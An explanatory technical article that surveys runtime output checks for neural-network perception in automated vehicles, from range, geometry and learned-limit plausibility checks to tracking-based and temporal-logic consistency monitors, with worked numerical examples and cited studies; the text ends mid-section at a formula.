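# Detecting Abnormal, Biased and Low-Confidence Outputs in Safety-Critical AI Perception

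## What driving AI puts out and how it goes wrong

An automated vehicle detects what is around it with neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. These networks use data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to produce a list of nearby objects, the course of the lane or the area that is free to drive on. Other software then steers and brakes based on these outputs. Some of the outputs are wrong. An output check is a function meant to catch these errors by examining an AI component's output while the vehicle runs and raising an alarm when that output looks wrong. A component that runs one or more output checks is called a monitor.

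Such checks are needed even when a network has been tested before release. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Nobody can fully specify the right answer for every image, and there are far too many possible images to test. Engineers can rarely follow how a network arrived at a result, and the network may give a wrong result a high confidence score.

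### From the camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, with a van ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb and a stop sign on the right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a model that divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A camera frame of this scene passes through all four stages.

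*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes much of the processing chain for a traffic-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 international specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Before any network runs, pre-processing software evens out the light, removes noise and resizes the image. It may also reject a frame that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera, and this rejection is already an output the vehicle can respond to.

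In the understanding stage, an object detector turns the frame into an object list. Each entry holds a class (such as "pedestrian"), the image coordinates of the corners of a box around the object, and a confidence score. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 and serves as a measure of the network's certainty. The car also needs each object's position in metres and its speed, which the same network or later software estimates. A single frame gives little information about speed, so speed is normally estimated from several frames or from radar.

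Other networks, or other branches of the same network, process the same frame. A segmentation map assigns each pixel a class, such as road, pavement, person or vehicle. A lane output describes the edges of the lane as curves, and a free-space output marks the ground with nothing standing on it. These outputs overlap, so a pedestrian missing from the object list may still appear as a patch of "person" pixels or as a gap in the free space.

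The object list then goes into a database together with information from other channels. Software uses these entries to build tracks, which are records that link successive detections of the same object. Hawkins notes that the database has a finite capacity, so the software must merge and discard objects. The pedestrian can therefore disappear from the database even though the detector reported her correctly.

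In the deciding stage, a planner predicts how the van and the pedestrian will move and produces a planned path, a series of positions with a time or speed for each. In the acting stage, controllers turn the path into commands such as a steering angle or a braking request, and the brakes respond. Some newer designs use one network trained to produce the planned path from camera images. The intermediate lists and maps then exist only if the designers add them, and without them a monitor has less to examine.

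### The basic errors

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the perception system does not report. A ghost object, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. Missing a stop sign may send the car straight into the junction. A ghost stop sign may make the car stop for no visible reason, and Hawkins points out that this invites a rear-end collision or a sudden overtaking manoeuvre by someone behind.

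The detector can also find an object but give it the wrong class. How much this matters depends on which classes it confuses. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) write in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that mistaking a person for road is far more critical than mistaking a bus for a truck, although a standard training formula treats both mistakes the same.

A reported position can be slightly or badly wrong, so engineers need a limit on the acceptable error. In the image, they use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area the two cover. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give 0.5 as the usual limit and choose 0.7 for their own safety-critical task. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the reported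 one sits 20 pixels too far to the left, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000. The ratio is 0.67, which passes at a limit of 0.5 but fails at 0.7. A box that fails counts as two errors, a ghost object where the detector put it and a missed object where the real one is. Error counts from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same limit.

The last basic error is an unstable result. Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that report an object only sporadically over a short video sequence, or with a widely varying score, although the images hardly change. Each correct frame looks fine on its own, but the tracking software has to decide whether an object that comes and goes is there. Abrecht and colleagues add that a late output can do the same harm as a false one.

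### What output checks look for

Output checks look for abnormal, biased and low-confidence outputs. An abnormal output breaks a stated limit on range, geometry, physics or consistency. A single frame is enough to detect a pedestrian five metres tall or a van whose wheels hover above the road, but detecting a van that jumps ten metres sideways takes two consecutive frames.

Low confidence also shows in a single frame, because each output comes with a score. The score is a weaker signal than it looks. It comes from the same network that may be wrong, and it is often poorly calibrated, meaning that scores don't match the observed share of correct outputs. A missed object has no score. Detectors normally drop every candidate below a threshold (Dario and colleagues computed 0.695 for theirs). An object that the network only partly recognised is therefore left off the list instead of appearing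 with a low score, so a check that reads only the remaining entries has no score to flag for it.

Output bias, an error that leans the same way over many outputs, cannot be detected from a single frame. For example, a network might place vehicles 2 metres too near on average, with individual estimates scattered around that average with a standard deviation of 3 metres. One estimate that is 2 metres short could be ordinary scatter. Over 100 independent comparisons, the uncertainty of the average shrinks to 0.3 metres, which is small enough to reveal the offset. These figures are illustrative, and a real monitor would need more comparisons because successive frames of the same vehicle are far from independent. The comparisons also require a reference, which is an independent source of information to check the output against. Without one, the bias would go undetected, because distances that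 are all too short can still be consistent with each other.

The word "bias" is confusing because people use it in several ways. It can mean a constant offset, as in a measuring instrument, and the 2-metre error is a bias of this kind. It can also mean unequal error rates, which a network can have without any offset. For example, it might miss 2% of walking pedestrians and 6% of wheelchair users, which becomes visible only when someone counts the misses in both groups. Some people also call a network biased when its output frequencies are skewed, so that it reports cars constantly and cyclists almost never. This need not be an error, since a perfect detector would do the same on a motorway. The biases that matter for checking outputs are an offset and a higher error rate for one group or condition, and a skewed count is at most a hint of either.

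Abrecht and colleagues use "data bias" to mean an imbalance in the training data. In their example, traffic recordings contain fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians. Such an imbalance may, but need not, cause unequal error rates. Developers who add data for the rare group may also change performance for other groups, and tests may not detect the change.

### Operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model behaviour

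Checking outputs is one of several ways to monitor an AI component, and the names for the other ways overlap badly. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the kind of threat each one addresses.

Operational design domain (ODD) monitoring checks whether the system is operating in the conditions engineers designed it for, such as types of road, weather, time of day and speed. It mostly applies fixed rules to data from additional sensors, and it can reject a situation before the network runs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring checks for inputs unlike the network's training data, for example, by comparing the brightness of an image with the range of brightness in the training set. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring searches the network's internal values or its outputs for signs that a particular result is wrong. This category includes output checks.

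Hodge and colleagues give traffic-sign examples that fit the same scheme. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in only a few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the data, yet the network fails to recognise it because the training settings that gave the best overall score left that sign unlearned. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as out-of-distribution in a broad sense. Dario and colleagues argue persuasively for applying the term only to input data, because when a detector finds something odd in the network's internal values, nobody can tell whether the image was strange or the network misread an ordinary one. Many methods with "out-of-distribution" in their name read internal values or outputs, so under the narrower definition they are monitors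 of model behaviour.

The distinction matters because unfamiliar inputs do not always produce errors and familiar ones sometimes do. A network that has learned to recognise a red octagon may still recognise it in fog, even if it was never trained on foggy images, because enough of the shape and colour remains visible. In the runway-detection experiment of Dario and colleagues, the network was still right on about 71% of images under the heaviest artificial fog. A network can also fail on a familiar scene, because training adjusts it to do well over a whole set of examples without guaranteeing a correct output for any one of them. Wrong labels in the training data can cause further mistakes. In 2024 Ferreira and colleagues cited a mean average precision (a combined measure of finding objects and placing them correctly) of about 63% for the leading detector on COCO, a standard benchmark whose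 test images they take to follow the same distribution as the training images. In the runway experiment, 12.7% of the ordinary test images passed both the operating-condition monitor and the unfamiliar-input monitor and still led to an error.

An alarm about an unfamiliar input is thus a warning of risk. Input monitoring will sometimes stop a correct output and will miss errors on ordinary images, which is a good reason to check outputs too. But input monitoring is still needed. When Dario and colleagues artificially corrupted the images, their model-behaviour monitor in most cases caught far fewer of the resulting errors than the input monitor did. They attribute this to the model-behaviour monitor's dependence on the network that the corruption disturbs.

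### Malfunctions and performance limits

The safety standards instead classify wrong outputs by their cause. If the stop sign is missing from the object list because a bit flipped in the processor's memory or a programmer swapped two coordinates, something is defective and the result is a malfunction. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers both random hardware faults, such as the flipped bit, and systematic faults, such as the swapped coordinates. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 to a pre-processing component that contains no AI, even when it is part of an AI system.

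Even when every chip and every line of code works as designed, the network can miss the sign because low sun shines into the camera. Replacing a part with an identical one would not help. This is a performance limit, and it falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, or gaps in a system's specification or performance. The certification company UL gives an example of a specification gap in which nobody required a certain animal in the training data, and the network later misses or misclassifies that animal on the road.

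*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. Its scope lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as separate sources of risk, so an output insufficiency is distinct from a defect. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues explain that, in this model, a network has a weakness (the functional insufficiency), and a triggering condition, such as a manipulated sticker in the scene, activates it. The network then produces an inadequate output (the output insufficiency), which may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

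A wrong output does not always make the car behave incorrectly. Abrecht and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that confuses an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop with another sign that also requires it. The car still behaves correctly. In other cases, incorrect behavior results only when several failures combine. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a passage of ISO 21448 on output insufficiencies that act alone or in combination with those of other elements.

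An output insufficiency is not always an abnormal output. When a system misses a stop sign, every remaining value in its object list is plausible, while a memory fault may produce a distance of minus 40 metres, which any range check would catch. An alarm does not show which kind of cause produced it, so engineers have to establish that separately. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026, so these terms may change.

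### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

Calling an output insufficient requires a definition of what would be sufficient. Hawkins derives one by working down from the vehicle. He starts with the tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and uses the number of signs a car is likely to meet to convert it into a permissible probability of missing any one sign. The system's architect then decides how many frames the detector must find a sign in before the car can respond safely. The car's maximum speed and worst-case braking performance determine how far from the sign this must happen. The example ends with three requirements.

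The first is that the component shall correctly detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres. Hawkins does not publish the calculation behind the 80 metres. By a rough estimate, a car that starts to brake after one second and slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance from about 58 km/h, so faster roads would need a longer distance.

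At a steady 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car covers the last 80 metres in about 173 frames, so the 95% requirement would allow eight misses on each approach. Scattered misses would do no harm if the tracking software bridges them. But the requirement applies to the share of frames and does not specify that each sign must reach 95%. If a test pools equal numbers of frames from twenty signs, a detector that finds nineteen of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth also scores exactly 95%. The limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles rules out such a detector only if somebody checks that limit as well.

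The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins most likely means that the component may report a nonexistent sign (a ghost sign) in fewer than one in a hundred such frames. But the requirement could also cover only ghost signs that the network scores above 0.99, in which case a ghost sign with a score of 0.98 would be acceptable. Even the first, stricter reading allows a ghost sign about every three seconds on average at 30 frames per second. The decision software can handle isolated ghost signs by waiting for several frames to agree. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign is harder to handle because it is likely to cause the same error in frame after frame.

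The third requirement is that the system shall detect stop signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins is concerned that a car may apply a sign to the wrong road, for instance when a sign for vehicles leaving the motorway makes a car on the main carriageway brake abruptly. At 80 metres, the permitted error is 1.5% of the distance, which is demanding for a single camera, and the requirement allows no exceptions.

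Developers can test all three requirements on recorded images because people have marked where the signs are. A car on the road has no such marks, so its monitor cannot calculate the share of frames in which the detector missed a sign, or how far a reported sign is from the true one. It can only look for errors that are evident from the outputs alone, such as a sign eight metres wide or a sign that disappears while the car is still driving towards it.

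## Range and plausibility checks on a single output

The simplest output checks need only one output and some knowledge of which values are possible. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, defines the plausibility of a neural network as the degree to which its outputs agree with established knowledge or expected behaviour. That knowledge may be as basic as the fact that distances are never negative, or as detailed as a list of the parts of a car. Keser also points out that a checker can find ghost objects but never missed objects if it runs only when there is a detection.

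### Invalid numbers and old outputs

Faulty arithmetic, such as dividing zero by zero, produces a special value called NaN, for "not a number". NaN is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a monitor that raises an alarm when a distance is below 0 or above 200 metres will let it through. Programmers have to write the monitor to accept a distance only if it is at least 0 and at most 200 metres. Other checks at this level confirm that the confidence score lies between 0 and 1 and that the left edge of a box is to the left of its right edge. These checks take very little computation and never reject a correct output.

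An object list can be out of date even if all its numbers are valid. At 50 km/h a car covers 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a list that is 0.3 seconds old places a stationary pedestrian ahead 4.2 metres too far away. The monitor compares the time the camera took the picture with the current time and rejects lists that are too old. This works only if the timestamp records the moment of exposure. If the software adds the timestamp when it sends the list, the monitor cannot detect delays inside the network. A camera that keeps delivering the same image with fresh timestamps also passes this check, and detecting that fault requires comparing successive frames.

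### Limits on size, speed and position

The next checks set limits for each class of object. The fastest sprinters reach a little over 12 metres per second, so a detected pedestrian moving at 20 metres per second is either an error or misclassified. The monitor must apply this limit to speed over the ground, not speed relative to the car. A pedestrian standing at the kerb ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h approaches it at almost 14 metres per second, so a limit on relative speed would wrongly reject her. The monitor can also check position, because a forward-facing camera with a 100-degree field of view can't see an object directly beside the car. Engineers set similar limits for steering angles and braking requests, based on how the car is moving.

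Each of these limits applies to one value at a time, so a reported pedestrian can pass them all with a height and a distance that are each possible but inconsistent with each other.

### Box height, distance and the road surface

A camera image links an object's size to its distance. In the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point that all the light passes through, the relation is:

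height in pixels = focal length × real height / distance

Engineers measure the camera's focal length during calibration and express it in pixels. For example, if the focal length is 1,200 pixels, a pedestrian is reported at 40 metres, and the monitor accepts real heights from 1.0 to 2.1 metres, the box should be between 30 and 63 pixels tall. A box of 110 pixels would imply a person 3.7 metres tall, so the monitor rejects the output. The check doesn't identify which part is wrong. The box may be too big, the distance may be too large, or the "pedestrian" may be an advertising column.

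The monitor misses smaller errors. A person 1.75 metres tall who is 36 metres away produces a box 58 pixels high. If the network reports 40 metres, the implied height is 1.94 metres, which is normal for a tall adult. For this person, the monitor accepts any reported distance from about 21 to 43 metres. Detecting a small but persistent distance error takes many comparisons with a reference.

Children get less protection from this check. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres is 66 pixels tall in the image, and so is a 2.1-metre adult at 38 metres. The network could therefore report the child at almost twice the true distance without triggering an alarm. The monitor can't simply narrow the limits, because they have to include both small children and tall adults.

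The check also cannot detect errors if the distance was calculated from the box height. Some single-camera systems assume that a pedestrian is about 1.7 metres tall and use that to calculate the distance. Putting this distance back into the formula always returns the assumed 1.7 metres, however wrong the distance is.

The lower edge of the box gives another estimate of distance. On a flat road, the point where an object touches the ground appears below the horizon by focal length × camera height / distance. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, feet at 40 metres appear 42 pixels below the horizon and feet at 36 metres appear 47 pixels below it. This doesn't depend on the person's height, so in principle it can reveal the 4-metre error that the height check missed. But the difference is only 5 pixels, and if the car's nose dips by one degree under braking, the image shifts by about 21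 pixels. A slope ahead has a similar effect. The ground check is more useful for nearby objects, whose base is far below the horizon, and for gross errors such as a car detected in the sky.

Both checks can reject a correct output when something hides part of a person. Suppose a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall stands 20 metres away behind a parked car that covers her lower 90 centimetres. A box around the visible part is 51 pixels tall, which implies a height of 0.85 metres. Its lower edge is 30 pixels below the horizon, where the feet of someone 56 metres away would be. The detector has reported the right distance to a pedestrian who may be about to step into the road, but its output fails both checks.

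### Limits learned from labelled images

Engineers can derive such rules from images in which people have marked the objects, instead of writing them by hand. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did this with KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They divided each image of 1,242 by 375 pixels into 54 regions. For each class of object, their program recorded which regions contained the centre of a labelled box, and the smallest and largest box sizes in each of those regions.

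While the vehicle runs, the monitor looks up each detection in this table. If no object of that class ever appeared in the region, it reports an abnormal location. If the class has appeared there but the size falls outside the recorded range, it reports an abnormal size. In one example, the detector misclassified a traffic light as a van, and the monitor raised an alarm because every van recorded in that part of the image was larger. The table reflects some of the pinhole geometry, since vehicles low in the image are usually close and therefore look large. It also depends on the camera's lens and mounting, so a different car would need a new table.

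Smaller regions allow tighter limits, but more of them will be empty because the recordings happen to contain no suitable example. An object near a border can fall into the neighbouring region after a tiny shift, so Chen and colleagues suggest entering such objects in the neighbouring regions as well.

Chen and colleagues built the table from eleven KITTI scenes and tested it on other scenes by corrupting correct labels. The monitor caught 27 of 34 wrong locations, with 5 false alarms, and 47 of 50 wrong sizes, with 6 false alarms. They attribute the weaker result for locations to the low diversity of the eleven scenes. More data should reduce the false alarms, but it will also fill more regions, so some wrong locations will pass the check.

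Randomly corrupting labels is a fairly artificial test, because a real detector makes its own kinds of mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the monitor on the outputs of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, in five scenes and checked the alarms by hand. The location and size checks raised 54 alarms, and 46 were correct. Only four concerned location. Nobody counted the errors that raised no alarm, so the share of real errors caught is unknown. The other part of the monitor, which runs after a tracking algorithm and looks for objects that change class or vanish between frames, raised another 732 alarms, so the single-frame location and size checks produced only about 7% of the total.

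### Looking for the parts of an object

A location table would accept a ghost pedestrian on the pavement if the box had a normal size. To catch this error, a monitor has to examine what is inside the box. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a small second network that cuts the box out of the image and checks it for parts. For a person these are the head, arms, torso, legs and hands, and for a car the wheels, windows, headlights, doors and number plate. The network classifies the object from its scores for these parts, and the monitor raises an alarm if the detector reported a different class. An engineer can see from the scores why a box failed, for example because the network found no head or torso.

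The first version's accuracy in recognising people fell from 89% to 34% when image brightness was artificially altered. Keser and colleagues added a filter that reduces the picture to edges and largely removes the effect of colour and lighting. The filter lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points but raised it to 86% under altered brightness. Snow and image noise remained difficult, with accuracy at about 65%.

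Recognising parts in test images was much easier than catching a detector's mistakes. Keser and colleagues tested the monitor on the detector SqueezeDet with KITTI images. They tested the monitor first unchanged and then after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the detector's errors. Both ghosts and badly placed boxes count as errors here.

| Object | Monitor | Alarms that were right | Errors caught |
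|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Unchanged | 96% | 7% |
| Car | Fine-tuned | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrian | Unchanged | 83% | 1% |
| Pedestrian | Fine-tuned | 72% | 95% |

Without fine-tuning, the monitor missed almost every error. Fine-tuning helped greatly, but for every 100 wrong pedestrian boxes, the monitor rejects 95 along with about 37 correct ones. Keser and colleagues wanted a monitor that works with any detector, because monitors made for one network take a lot of work to adapt whenever that network changes. A monitor trained on SqueezeDet's errors may well have the same problem. They describe the fine-tuning as needing few examples, although these came from about 3,700 images.

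In a separate test on ghosts, with the detector YOLOv5 and images from COCO, the unchanged monitor caught only 4% of supposed ghost people and 12% of supposed ghost cars. Keser and colleagues looked at more than 50 of the ghosts it missed and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate labels. Many of these detections may therefore have been correct, so the 4% probably understates how well the monitor works, though it is unclear by how much without better labels.

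Partly hidden objects are a problem here too. A box that shows half a person may be correct, because a car hides the rest, or the detector may have misplaced it. Boxes in KITTI and COCO cover only the visible part of an object, and the monitor receives only the image inside the box, so the two cases look alike. Keser and colleagues suggest including a small margin around the box, which might show the object in front.

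*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) extends the idea to radar. A network estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement, and a physical model then calculates the reflections that such a vehicle should produce. The model accounts for which sides face the radar and how strongly bodywork and wheels reflect. It also includes the spread of speeds from rolling wheels, which arises because the top of a tyre moves forward at twice the speed of the car. The program compares the expected and measured reflections using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. It repeats this with the estimated vehicle turned to different angles and keeps the angle that fits best.

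On 1,192 frames of real radar data, the method improved heading accuracy by about 19% compared with the network alone. It needs no earlier frames, which is useful just before a crash, when a vehicle may appear too suddenly for tracking to stabilize. But it corrects headings, and it will always find a best-fitting angle, even if the box is a ghost. To use it as an output check, engineers would have to decide how poor the best match may be before the monitor raises an alarm. And because the model uses the same radar data as the network, a distorted measurement can cause errors in both.

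Other checks use only the labels attached to a detection. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) includes a driving task in which a road user or traffic light has several labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Some combinations are contradictory, such as a traffic light that is overtaking. A rule can reject these, but it will accept any combination that makes sense, even one that doesn't match the image.

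*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about the surrounding traffic. If a group of cars is crossing the junction from the side, the light facing the automated vehicle is probably red. If several cars leave a lane at the same point and there is no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the lane, even if the detector has reported nothing. Such a rule can reveal a missed object, which a check on one detection cannot do. However, it is not a check on a single output, because the program groups other vehicles' movements over 20 seconds.

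In a driving simulator, these rules improved the accuracy of red-light detection in all eight recordings of the main test, from 48% to 85% in one and from 35% to 41% in another. The network alone was only 24% to 76% accurate, which is poor for a yes-or-no question, so a better network would probably gain less from the rules. Kimbrell and colleagues also report 100% accuracy for stopped vehicles blocking the road, but every recording in that test contained the collective lane change that triggers the rule. In a harder test with animals that the network had never seen, the network alone found none of them, and adding the rules raised the share found to about 30%.

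### Choosing limits from physics or data

Engineers can choose limits for an object list more easily than for most other parts of a network because its values are in metres and metres per second, which people understand well. Dario and colleagues note that rules about a network's internal values are opaque and give little information about the vehicle's safety.

A physical limit excludes impossible values. It hardly ever rejects a correct output, but it is often so wide that large errors pass. A percentile limit also excludes values that are possible but rare in the data. For example, an engineer might sort the heights of all labelled pedestrians and cut off the lowest and highest 0.1%. This gives a narrower range, and the rate of false alarms is known as long as traffic resembles the data. Chen and colleagues use the smallest and largest labelled values as limits. These accept every labelled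 example, but a single wrong label can permanently widen the range.

Many limits combine physics with empirical values. The 2.1-metre limit in the pinhole example is empirical, although it looks physical. Some people are taller, and a child sitting on a parent's shoulders makes an even taller shape. Engert and colleagues use equations for radar reflection but set the reflectivity of wheels and bodywork empirically.

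With two pedestrians in view at 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per pedestrian per frame produces one false alarm about every eight seconds on average. More seriously, these alarms are not spread evenly over all pedestrians. The same unusual person is likely to fail the check in frame after frame, so waiting for several failures in a row before raising an alarm does not help her.

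A limit on box shape derived from walking pedestrians may reject a wheelchair user, for example. Someone sitting in a wheelchair is perhaps 1.3 metres tall and passes the height limit, but seen from the side, the person and the chair are almost as wide as they are tall. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck as a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. From behind, an upright truck might be 2.5 metres wide and 4 metres tall. On its side, these measurements swap, and recordings of ordinary traffic may contain no truck of that shape. If the monitor deletes the truck from the object list, the car may drive into it.

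It is therefore sensible to use physical limits to reject values and data-derived limits only to flag them as doubtful. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, lists removal, correction and additional queries as ways to handle an error. For the overturned truck, removal would be the worst choice. The software could instead drop the doubtful class and keep the object as an unknown obstacle until another source confirms or contradicts it.

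### Hardware faults that stay in range

Range checks catch only some hardware faults. Suppose the memory stores a distance of 40 metres in the standard 32-bit floating-point format and one bit flips. Of the 32 possible results, a limit of 0.5 to 200 metres catches six, including minus 40 metres and 10,240 metres. Another eighteen change the distance by half a metre or less and hardly matter. The remaining eight are 2.5, 32, 41, 42, 44, 56, 80 and 160 metres, all within the limit. If the object is a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall, the pinhole check rejects 2.5, 56, 80 and 160 metres and accepts the other four.

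A flipped bit in the network's stored weights is harder to detect, because the network keeps calculating with the wrong weight and the result may still look like an ordinary object list. Error-correcting memory can repair such a flip before it does harm, which is better than trying to recognise its effects afterwards.

Camera faults also tend to leave the detector's output values plausible. Ferreira and colleagues mention shifted pixels and noise among the effects of defective sensors. If a fault moves the whole image down by 20 pixels, every bounding box moves with it, and the ground check cannot distinguish this from a change in the car's pitch. Noise may make the detector miss objects. If the camera delivers a black image and nothing rejects it before the network runs, the object list will probably be empty. An empty list violates no limit on size, speed or position, and it is also the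 correct output on an empty road.

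## Consistency checks over time

A monitor can detect perception errors by comparing successive outputs. For example, if one object list contains a pedestrian in the open, 15 metres ahead, and the next list, a thirtieth of a second later, is empty, the empty list is almost certainly wrong because nobody can leave the scene that quickly. The monitor can also detect an object that vanishes and returns, a class that flips from cyclist to pedestrian and back, or a van whose reported position shifts further sideways than a van could move in that time.

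Before any such comparison, software has to work out which detections in successive frames belong to the same object.

### How software builds a track

For each frame, tracking software usually first predicts where each tracked object should be. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second, for example, should have moved 15 centimetres after a tenth of a second. The software then matches each new detection to a nearby prediction, and some trackers also compare the appearance of the two objects. Next it calculates the difference between the measured and predicted positions, which engineers call the innovation.

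In the last step, the software updates the track by moving it part of the way towards the measurement. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this, calculates how far from two variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

share of the gap = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The variances are 0.09 and 0.16 square metres, so the track moves 36% of the way from the predicted position to the measured one. A detection that matches no prediction starts a new track, and the software deletes a track that has received no detections for some time.

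### The normalised innovation test

The gap from the third step can serve as an output check, but only in relation to the gap that normal noise would produce. The normalised innovation test therefore squares the gap on each axis and divides it by the expected variance:

score = (gap in x)² / (variance in x) + (gap in y)² / (variance in y)

The expected variance is the sum of the prediction and measurement variances. In the example this is 0.25 m² per axis, so the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If the errors on the two axes are correlated, engineers use the general form νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of gaps and S is their covariance matrix.

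If the errors follow a normal distribution, a two-axis score exceeds a limit L with probability e^(−L/2), so a limit of 9.21 accepts 99% of correct measurements. A gap of 1.2 metres in one direction and 0.9 metres in the other scores 9.0 and passes. A gap of 1.4 and 0.9 metres scores 11.1, so the monitor flags it. The monitor accepts any measurement within about 1.52 metres of the predicted position.

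That circle is large for a pedestrian, who would have to run at 15 metres per second to get 1.5 metres from her predicted position in a tenth of a second. The test accepts the gap because ordinary detection noise could have caused it. The update step then moves the track 0.43 and 0.32 metres towards a position that may be wrong.

The test also raises many false alarms. With 20 objects and 10 frames per second, the monitor runs 200 tests per second, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces two false flags per second. Raising the limit to 18.4 reduces the rate to one false flag every 50 seconds but widens the circle to 2.15 metres. The monitor can also wait for several flags in a row before it raises an alarm.

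These figures are illustrative and depend on using the correct variance. If rain increases the true standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.7 metres, about 9.5% of correct measurements fail the test, or 19 per second. The circle can also become too wide. If a pedestrian goes undetected for a second, the standard deviation of her predicted position might grow to 1.5 metres and the circle's radius to 4.7 metres. The test could then accept a detection of someone else nearby as hers.

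The test can miss large jumps. Many trackers use the same score to decide which matches to allow, so a detection five metres from the prediction matches nothing and starts a new track. The old track continues without a detection, so the test has no pair to compare. A monitor should therefore also check for tracks that begin or end in the middle of the camera's view.

### Model assertions

Engineers can also write rules about sequences as code. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed short functions that examine a model's inputs and outputs and return a severity score for suspected errors. The idea comes from assertions in ordinary programming, which test conditions that should always hold while a program runs.

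To define a consistency rule, the developer supplies an identifier for each object, the attributes that should stay the same (such as the class) and a time T. By default, an object may appear or disappear only once within T seconds. A car may enter the picture, but one that appears, disappears and reappears within T seconds breaks the rule. Kang and colleagues called the check for brief gaps "flicker" and the check for objects that are present too briefly "appear".

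They tested both rules on video of a street at night, using a detector trained on still images. For each rule, they picked 50 alarms at random and checked them by hand. The detector had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. In the remaining cases, the software had assigned the wrong identifier, either confusing two objects or splitting one into two. These figures are very good, but they don't measure how many errors the rules missed.

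The rules also caught errors that the detector had scored highly. Among the ten highest-scoring errors for each rule, some scored at about the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a check for low confidence would miss them. In flicker errors the missing box has no score, so Kang and colleagues averaged the scores of the boxes before and after the gap. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code, including shared functions.

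The flicker rule raises its alarm only when the object comes back, which is a drawback in a moving vehicle because the vehicle has to respond during the gap. If a car vanishes for good, the rule raises no alarm, because it permits a single transition. The delay hardly matters when analysing stored video. Kang and colleagues' software filled the gaps from neighbouring frames and used the results as training labels. Together with other automatic corrections, this raised the detector's mean average precision on the street video from 34.4% to 49.9% without any new human labels.

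Consistency checks over time also depend on frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker rule on the driving dataset NuScenes because its two labelled frames per second were too few. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres between those frames.

### Rules in temporal logic

To test a rule such as "objects should not flicker", we must first specify how long a gap may last and which objects count. Temporal logic is a notation for exact statements about sequences, with operators such as "always", "previous" and "until". Its older forms suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, but an object list changes length from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds a way to refer to every object in a frame, along with its identifier, class and confidence score. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*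 (Balakrishnan, Puranic et al., 2019) applied TQTL to the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet and found that it gives useful information even without labels for the true objects, which a monitor on the road never has.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks these rules frame by frame as the data arrives. One of their rules reads, in English: if an object in the current frame has a high confidence score and is far from the edges of the image, it must also have existed in the previous frame with a sufficiently high score. In slightly simplified notation, this becomes:

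∀a: ( P(a) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(a) ) ⇒ Previous( ∃b: b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7 )

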